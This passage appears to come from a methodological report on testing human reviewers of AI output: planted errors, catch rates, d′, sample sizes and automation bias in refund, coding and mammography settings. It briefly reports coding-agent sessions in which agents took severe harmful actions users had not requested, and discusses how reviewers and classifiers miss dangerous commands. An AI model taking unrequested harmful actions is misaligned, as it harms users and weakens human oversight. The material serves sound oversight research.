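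For everyday work, the company can base its list on facts that nobody could know beforehand, such as a formula that the agent wrote ten minutes ago or this morning's blood test for a patient the doctor has never met. Refund policies and drug side effects are less suitable because a reviewer may remember them. If the log shows that a reviewer never opened the source of a listed fact, and the fact was not available anywhere else, she made her decision without it.

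For sources the log doesn't record, the approval page can include a short field where the reviewer names the source and what she found there. "Checked by hand, 21/31 of €93 is €63" takes a few seconds to write, and someone else can verify it. An entry of just "checked" adds no evidence beyond the approval itself. If the log and the field are both empty, the company should ask the reviewer how she checked the change before concluding that she didn't.

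## Planting known errors and counting how many are caught

To find out whether a developer who opens the right evidence would notice an error in it, the company has to know where the errors are before she looks. The simplest way is to plant some itself. These are called seeded errors, and the share she catches is a direct estimate of her catch rate.

### Planting errors in billing changes

The subscription company starts with errors its agent has actually made. It can collect them from customer complaints, bug reports and audits of earlier changes, sort them into types, and plant each type about as often as it occurs. Wrong numbers are the easiest errors to plant, but an agent can also leave something out, such as the rule for customers who cancel during a free trial. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI tools that write up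 medical consultations, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. A hospital that tested its doctors only with altered doses would not learn how they handle omissions, the most common kind of error.

Next, the company needs changes that it has verified are otherwise correct. If a change contains a real error that nobody knew about, a developer who rejects it for that error will seem to have raised a false alarm. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use notes written by clinicians as their correct versions. They compared 98 of these notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. They had to repair the notes before planting errors.

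The planted error also has to be a real error. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Code can also set the same value in more than one place, so changing the month length in one file may have no effect if another file overrides it. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning research, had people check its planted flaws. They compared the original design with the altered one and chose the sounder one without knowing which was which. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. The company could ask two developers who aren't taking the test to do the same.

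The planted changes then go into the ordinary queue, with the usual summaries, test results and sender. A planted error that looks odd attracts attention that a natural one wouldn't. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, the model's first lookup landed on the line with the planted error about twice as often as a random lookup would have. The model may have been good at choosing lines, or the false figures may have looked wrong.

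The test measures whether reviewers catch planted errors, so the company can't rely on them to stop those errors. Its release system should block every change on a list of planted errors, even if a developer approves it. The system should also remove each change as soon as the reviewer decides on it, before a colleague builds on it or the agent copies the mistake into other code. At the end of the test, someone should use the list to confirm that every planted error is gone.

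The developer has to give a reason when she rejects a change, since rejecting it over the variable names doesn't count as catching the error. The company also needs to record how many verified correct changes she rejects and check her reasons, in case she has found a real error that the verification missed.

Finally, the company tells the developers which changes it planted and what was wrong with them. If it does this after each decision, they learn from their misses, so the catch rate in the third month may no longer show how they would review without the feedback. The company should tell them immediately if it wants to improve review, but wait until the test is over if it wants to measure ordinary review.

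### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used a similar method for years. Officers who screen baggage hardly ever see a real bomb, so at many airports software projects stored X-ray images of weapons onto the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this gives officers more threats to look for and frequent feedback, and gives the airport each officer's hit rate, which is another name for the catch rate. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

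The average hit rate at one European airport was 88%. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers there to rate 600 of the projected images, and estimated that 34% of such images looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Images were more often unrealistic when the software projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

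An officer can catch an unrealistic image by noticing that it is fake, which doesn't help the officer find a real gun. If the officers had caught every unrealistic image, they would have needed to catch only 82% of the realistic ones to average 88%. The hit rate also ignores false alarms, as any catch rate does on its own.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that clinical laboratories in the United States must process test samples, whose correct results they don't know, alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. Laboratory staff who recognise a test sample still have to work out what is in it, but a developer who recognises a planted change already knows that something is wrong with it, which is most of the answer. The company can make recognition less useful by also planting correct changes of the same kind. Pistillo and colleagues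 want AI companies to plant flaws across their agents' work, and note that nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what AI monitors flag.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran this kind of test on people supervising a coding agent and published the result in August 2026. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built workspace. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing harmful could run if the participant approved it. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

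Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The 95% interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance has little effect on the estimate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so all testers counted equally in the result, but the test can't measure how good any particular tester was.

Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and they refused 6 that it allowed. From these figures we can work out how useful the testers would have been as a second check:

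| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Having them review the commands it let through would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had known that a prompt had already passed an automatic check, they might have looked at it harder or trusted it more.

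Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, and it fits users' reports that permission prompts start to look alike. But each person saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic was comparing different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

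The 13.6% is also a poor estimate of how often programmers stop dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and someone whose customer database is at risk would probably be more careful. But other features of the test should have made the command easier to catch. It was plainly dangerous, it may not have fitted the task because it replaced what the agent was about to do, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more attentive. Nobody knows whether these features outweigh the effect of having nothing to lose. The test also can't separate testers who never read the command from those who read it and didn't see the danger.

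Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome a low figure, because the article announces that the classifier will replace most permission prompts. The article doesn't list the commands. Its text calls the participants "professional testers", but a chart reproduced in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) calls them developers. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

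Outside responses have added little evidence about the human figure. Willison, an independent programmer who often writes about the security of coding agents, agreed that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of a separate claim about attacks hidden in web pages and files. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated the company's numbers. Neither tried to rerun the test.

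The study is good evidence that a large group of paid testers, after many routine prompts, will mostly approve a command they should refuse. The catch rate was 13.6%, and it would have to be much higher with a different vendor and workspace to be reliable. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

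### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them, or simply by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but they overlap with correct ones, so she must pick a threshold and reject outputs above it. Lowering the threshold raises both her catch rate and her wrongful override rate.

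The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right outputs, measured in standard deviations. If impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the catch rate *c*, and the false-alarm rate is the wrongful override rate *f*. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.90. She compares with other reviewers like this:

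| Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| 80% | 15% | 1.88 |
| 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |

The reviewer with the 15% override rate catches many more errors than the one with the 5% rate because she rejects outputs more readily. By this measure, she is no better at recognising errors. The reviewer at 20% and 20% does no better than chance.

The subscription company's target of catching 90% of errors and wrongly rejecting 5% of correct changes requires a d′ of about 2.93. A developer with a d′ of 1.90 can't meet it by being more suspicious, because to catch 90% of the errors she would also have to reject about 27% of the correct changes. To meet the target, she needs better evidence, more time or more training.

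By the same formula, the testers' d′ in Anthropic's test depends heavily on the missing false-alarm rate. If they also refused 1% of harmless commands, their d′ was about 1.2. If they refused 3%, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts of all kinds, it was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, it was zero, meaning the 143 catches were due to chance.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes using seeded errors and d′ to measure how well people could check work if their automated checker broke down. The same people are tested with and without the checker. In the paper's model, the squares of d′ add up across independent sources of evidence, so the difference between the two squares measures the checker's contribution. In the paper's illustration, an organisation's staff catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it, at a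 5% false-alarm rate, so their d′ falls from 2.99 to 1.64. Testing them only with the checker running would not have revealed this drop.

However, d′ can mislead when reviewers differ in how readily they reject. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport officers search X-ray images, sometimes deciding as they normally would and sometimes flagging bags more readily. The officers' d′ fell when they flagged more bags, though an instruction shouldn't have made them any worse at seeing weapons. The likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to see than others. This spreads out the impressions that dangerous bags leave, and the formula assumes an equal spread. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating

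d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false-alarm rate)]

where *s* is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. They suggest a value of 0.5, based on a second experiment with 124 officers. With that value, the reviewer who catches 60% at a 5% override rate scores 1.36, and the one who catches 80% at 15% scores 1.72. The two looked equally skilled by d′, and now the more suspicious one looks clearly better.

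AI errors probably vary in difficulty as well, but 0.5 may not be the right value for code. The company can estimate the value by asking developers to rate, say from 1 to 6, how confident they are that each change is wrong. Each point on the scale can then serve as a threshold, so a single test yields several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Otherwise, the company should compare only developers with similar wrongful override rates.

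### How many errors to plant

Small tests give very uncertain catch rates. If a developer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors, but 20 can be enough to disprove a claim. Someone who really catches 90% of errors would almost never catch only 12 of 20, so the company could drop its claim about this developer straight away.

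Supporting the claim takes more data. To be 95% confident that she catches more than 90% of errors, the company needs to seed 29 errors if she catches them all, or 46 if she misses one. These tests are hard to pass. A developer who catches 95% of errors would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time. To support the other half of the claim, that she rejects at most 5% of correct changes, she would have to review 59 correct changes without rejecting any.

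Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 clean cases give d′ a standard error of about 0.25 when the reviewer catches half of the errors and has a 5% false-alarm rate. An estimate of 1.64 would then have a 95% interval from roughly 1.15 to 2.13, which is narrow enough to rule out the 2.93 that the company wants but too wide to detect a small decline from one year to the next. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. At a low false-alarm rate, most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases because the estimate depends heavily on a handful of wrongful rejections.

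These calculations treat every decision as independent, but decisions aren't independent when they involve the same few people or the same few errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of them on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Even so, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy. This is worrying, and one unusually hard error doesn't explain it, because at least 13 physicians missed each of the four. But the 80 chances to catch an error involved only four errors, and a different four could easily have given a different average.

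To correct roughly for repeated decisions by the same developer, the company should divide the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of seeded errors each developer reviews and *r* is the correlation between two decisions by the same developer. With 20 developers, five errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 decisions provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. The company should also avoid planting 100 copies of the 30-day-month error, since a developer who has learned to look for one will find the rest.

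### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. When half were cancerous, they missed a smaller share and raised more false alarms. Training doesn't necessarily remove the effect. A 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), reports in its title that newly trained airport screeners "miss rare targets, too".

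Part of the explanation is that "nothing wrong" is usually the right answer when errors are rare, so people want stronger evidence before they reject anything. A reviewer who does this isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose her d′ is 2, she considers a missed error and a wrongful rejection equally bad, and she sets her threshold to make as few mistakes as possible:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
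|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her ability is the same in every row. Missed errors are usually worse than wrongful rejections, and when they are, she should reject more readily in every row. Her catch rate will still fall as errors become rarer.

She also has less reason to search, because the best checking time falls as the error rate falls. If the company's agent has a 1% error rate and planted errors raise the total to 10%, a sensible developer who notices the difference will check for much longer. With the costs in the earlier checking-time example, the test could then show a 92% catch rate for someone who catches 15% of errors in an ordinary month.

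The seeding rate may also explain some of the differences between published results. More than a third of the assistant actions that Yan's participants saw were overreaching, and they blocked most of those. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session, often among dozens of other prompts, and refused it far less often. The tasks, the people and the bad actions also differed, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the seeding rate.

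A second experiment by Epping and colleagues shows that known cases can change how people treat the rest of their work. On a commercial platform, 290 people judged the same kind of cell images. Two thirds of the images stood in for ordinary work, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers, which people saw after each decision. Of these known cases, 20% were cancerous for some people and 50% for others. The 50% group also missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary work, where the rate was 20% for everyone, but they raised more false alarms there.

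An organisation may want this effect, and airports project images of weapons onto bag scans partly to make threats less rare. But it is a problem if the organisation wants to know how well people review when nobody is planting errors. To measure that, it should plant so few that the total error rate hardly changes. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, planting one error in every 200 changes raises the total to about 2.5%. Collecting 100 planted errors then takes 20,000 changes, which is ten weeks for a company that reviews 400 a day and nearly two years for one that reviews 200 a week.

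A smaller company could instead run a short session with many planted errors to measure how well developers can tell wrong changes from right ones. It could also plant errors at a low rate in daily work. If developers catch 85% in the session but only 3 of 15 in daily work, they know how to find the errors but mostly don't look for them or don't reject what they find. Even with only 15 errors, that gap is too large to be chance. The company should report the rate at which it planted errors next to the catch rate.

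### Errors that nobody planted

A catch rate applies only to the kinds of error in the test. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have suggested that the systems together caught everything. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

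Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI systems that check medical notes. The systems had to tell a correct note from a flawed version, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed version contained an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it left a fact out. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, however, caught omissions about as often as other errors. A company therefore needs to test its staff and its AI reviewers separately to find out which errors each will miss.

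The average catch rate across error types depends on how many of each type the company plants. Suppose developers catch 90% of wrong amounts and 30% of missing rules. If the company plants equal numbers of each, the average is 60%. But if 80% of the agent's real errors are missing rules and the rest are wrong amounts, developers would catch 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%, or 42%, of the real errors. The company should report the catch rate for each type separately and, if it needs a single figure, weight the rates by how often each type occurs among real errors.

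Even errors of the right type may be easier to catch when a person plants them than when an AI makes them, because an AI's own mistakes tend to look like the normal code around them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. A ratio of 1 means the planted errors were a fair substitute. Suppose a thorough audit finds 50 of the AI's own errors, and developers had missed 30 of them, or 60%. If they missed 40% of the planted errors, the ratio is 1.5, and the test with planted errors overstated how well they catch the AI's errors.

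Ghanem proposes this but hasn't yet tried it. The calculation needs a set of natural errors, which are scarce when the AI is reliable, and the audit can include only errors that the auditors can find. It is still the most direct check on whether the results of a seeded test apply to ordinary work, and 50 natural errors are enough to reveal a large difference. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever the model changes, since a new model may make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Ghanem also recommends replacing the planted errors regularly so that nobody can learn them.

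## Comparing judgments made with and without the AI's advice

A planted error can show that a reviewer accepted a wrong answer, but not that the AI caused her mistake. Suppose a support worker at the subscription company decides which customers qualify for a refund, and an AI recommends yes or no in each case. If she wrongly refuses a customer after the AI recommended refusing, she might have refused without the recommendation too. To learn what she would decide without it, researchers either ask for her answer before she sees the recommendation or hide the recommendation in some cases.

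### Asking first or hiding the advice

In a before-and-after design, the same person answers each case twice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Participants read someone's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they answered again and gave a new confidence rating. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, since the AI only advises and the person decides.

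The design records which answers changed after the advice and whether they changed for the better. It is now close to standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used it.

This comparison requires an extra answer per case, and many of those answers aren't much use. When the support worker's first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether she would have followed the AI. If she is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on only 26 cases in 100. She is right and the AI wrong in just 8 of those 26, so the company needs about 1,250 cases to observe 100 in which she could stick to a correct answer or abandon it. One analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 usable disagreements from 27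 people, an average of fewer than eight each.

The company could instead have the AI make a recommendation in every case but hide it from the support worker in a random half. Once someone has worked out the right answers, the company takes the cases where the AI was wrong and compares her accuracy with and without the recommendation. The difference is the average effect of wrong advice on her accuracy. She answers each case only once, so she works as usual on the cases where she sees the recommendation.

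This design measures only the advice's average effect. If her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the advice may have turned 10 right answers in 100 wrong, or turned 15 wrong and corrected 5 others. The design also requires many cases. To detect that fall with 80% power, the company needs about 350 wrong recommendations in each half. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 14,000 cases, unless the company plants wrong recommendations.

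Researchers can also randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial of this kind in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial is decent evidence that access didn't help much. It can't show why, because nobody recorded the physicians' own diagnoses before they consulted the model. They might have rejected good suggestions or asked poor questions.

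### Eight refund decisions

Here are eight decisions by the support worker, with her answers before and after she saw the AI's:

| Case | Correct answer | Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
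| 7 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | No | No | No |

Raees and Papangelis list the measures that researchers commonly calculate from such data. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the last two in this table:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 6/8 = 75% |
| Switch fraction | answers changed after the advice ÷ all cases | 2/8 = 25% |
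| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice | 1/2 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice | 1/2 = 50% |

The 75% agreement rate overstates how often she followed the AI's advice. In four of the six matching cases (1, 2, 3 and 8), she had given the same answer before she saw the recommendation. She switched to the AI's answer only in cases 4 and 7. Agreement can be high even if nobody reads the advice. If a person and an AI are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of cases.

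RAIR and RSR leave out the cases where the first answer matches the AI's. They have to be read together, because someone who never changes her answer has an RSR of 100% and an RAIR of 0%, and someone who always copies the AI has the reverse. Comparing RAIR with 1 − RSR, which is how often a person gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, shows whether she can tell good advice from bad. For the support worker both are 50%, so when she and the AI disagreed, she was as likely to adopt wrong advice as correct advice.

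RSR also differs from the catch rate. The AI was wrong in cases 6, 7 and 8, and she rejected its answer only in case 6, so her catch rate is 33%. RSR excludes case 8 because she was wrong before the AI gave its answer. Excluding it makes sense for measuring the AI's influence, but the customer in that case still didn't get the refund.

For answers that are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

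weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose the program calculated €62 for the customer who should get €63 back. One worker first estimates €60 and then settles on €61.50. Another correctly works out €63 but settles on €62.25. Both have a weight of 0.75, though the first moved towards the right answer and the second moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the AI's. According to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often give less weight to advice that is further from their first judgment, so the weight can change even if people check just as carefully. The company should therefore compare workers' weights only on the same cases.

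### What the pair of measures adds

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it.

Participants who saw only the verdict had an RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, meaning that they adopted correct advice 29.6% of the time and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. These rates are low and almost equal, so participants seem to have been reluctant to change any answer, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants shown the highlighted words adopted 38.9% of the correct advice and 30.5% of the wrong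 advice, so the highlighting may have helped a little, but the rise in RAIR was on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). Participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so they had little knowledge with which to judge the advice.

A single score for "appropriate reliance" can hide this distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people rejected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). With explanations, they were slightly more willing to follow the AI in general, which raises such a score whenever most of the advice is right. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI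 Reliance*) found that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI easier to understand.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR, but nobody can do that if some of the AI's errors are undetectable. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with the best that a rational person could do with the same information. They distinguish between following the AI too often or too rarely overall and following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases.

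Suppose the support worker decides 100 refund requests. Her first answer matches the AI's in 60 of them, and 55 of those answers are right. They disagree on the other 40, half of which involve free trials. The AI is right in 15 of the 20 disagreements about ordinary requests, but in only 5 of the 20 about free trials. A rational person who had learned this would follow the AI on ordinary requests and keep her own answer on free trials.

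The support worker adopts the AI's answer in 24 of the 40 disagreements, and it is right in 13 of those. Of the 16 first answers that she keeps, 9 are right. Guo and colleagues' method compares four totals:

| How the decisions are made | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always using her first answer, or always using the AI's (baseline, *R*₀) | 75 |
| As she actually made them (*B*) | 77 |
| Following the AI in 24 disagreements, chosen as well as possible (*R*ₘ) | 83 |
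| Following the AI in the 20 ordinary disagreements only (benchmark, *R*) | 85 |

To reach 83, she would follow the AI in all 20 ordinary disagreements and in 4 of the free-trial ones. The two losses are shares of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = (85 − 83) ÷ 10 = 20%

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = (83 − 77) ÷ 10 = 60%

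The remaining 20% is the improvement she achieved over the baseline. She follows the AI somewhat too often, in 60% of disagreements instead of 50%, but most of her loss comes from following it in the wrong ones. Telling her that the AI handles free trials badly would therefore be much more useful than a general warning to trust it less.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from people not recognising which of the AI's answers to follow. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little.

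They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' own answers, so careful review could not have produced a good result. A company can check for this beforehand by estimating the baseline and the benchmark from a small set of marked cases.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, because nobody knows how often the AI is right on similar cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the rational person know the outcome of each case, which sets the benchmark too high and exaggerates the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases, which sets the benchmark too low. The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's own or the AI's, so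 it doesn't cover a worker who settles on a third figure, such as €61.50.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied how 27 radiologists responded to wrong advice from what they believed was an AI. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested rating was correct for the first 10, which built up trust in the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

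| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, correct advice raised it by about 50 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 10. The published summary describes no unaided readings that would show which is closer to the truth. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and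 that no patient depended on the ratings.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each case had one version with a correct AI risk estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and the researchers randomly allocated residents to a set of versions. Using the same cases for both kinds of estimate meant that wrong advice couldn't look harmful just because it came with harder cases. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with correct estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. The rate for advanced residents barely differed, at 90.7% with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

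This experiment also had no condition without AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted a resident as showing automation bias whenever the resident's wrong answer matched the AI's, but some residents would probably have given that answer anyway, since early-stage residents put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group even with correct advice.

In the Nottingham study summarised in *Automation bias in action*, ten British screening readers judged 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. They did much worse with the AI on cancers it had missed, as the study's eye-tracking results would suggest. They did better with it on healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged, with the typical reader correctly clearing 39% of these women, compared with 21% alone.

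Among the healthy women whom the AI flagged, readers wrongly recalled about 79% without the AI's advice and about 61% with it. A hospital that saw only the second figure might well have blamed automation bias. The way the system displayed its scores may explain the drop. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and readers may have found a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's images with marks of 35% or lower. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious in them without the AI, but only two did with it.

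Everyone in that study read without the AI first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. Having half the readers start with the AI would have avoided this problem.

False alarms misled beginners in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers in each group, one unusually suggestible person could account for much of the difference. Still, this study and the one by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues support the finding by Dratsch and colleagues that beginners are more easily misled. They also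 suggest that experts may sometimes resist wrong advice almost entirely, which is unexpected given the 2023 figures.

People may treat AI advice the same way they treat other advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### How a first answer changes the review

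Asking for a first answer may itself improve the review. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist writing for AuntMinnieEurope, advises residents to form their own reading before they open the AI's. He calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring", which means staying too close to an answer one has already seen. If he is right, a hospital that asks for first answers during a test but not in daily work will overestimate how well its radiologists resist wrong advice.

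Guo and colleagues found some evidence of such an effect when they reanalyzed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's recommendation together with the question. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to following the AI as often as they should, without helping them choose when to follow it.

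Giving a first answer could also make people more stubborn, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR. Someone who has just written "no" may defend it even against good advice. The company can test how much asking for a first answer matters by doing so in only a random half of the cases. If the support worker rejects wrong recommendations about equally often in both halves, being asked probably makes little difference to her.

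Other parts of these experiments also make people more careful than they would be at work. The participants in *More Isn't Always Better* had to identify what the AI had highlighted before they could continue, so the experiment can't show whether people would normally read an explanation. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, mostly in brief encounters with an unfamiliar AI. Someone who has used the same system for a year may have learned when to ignore it, or may have stopped paying attention to it.

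### Having an answer is not the same as checking one

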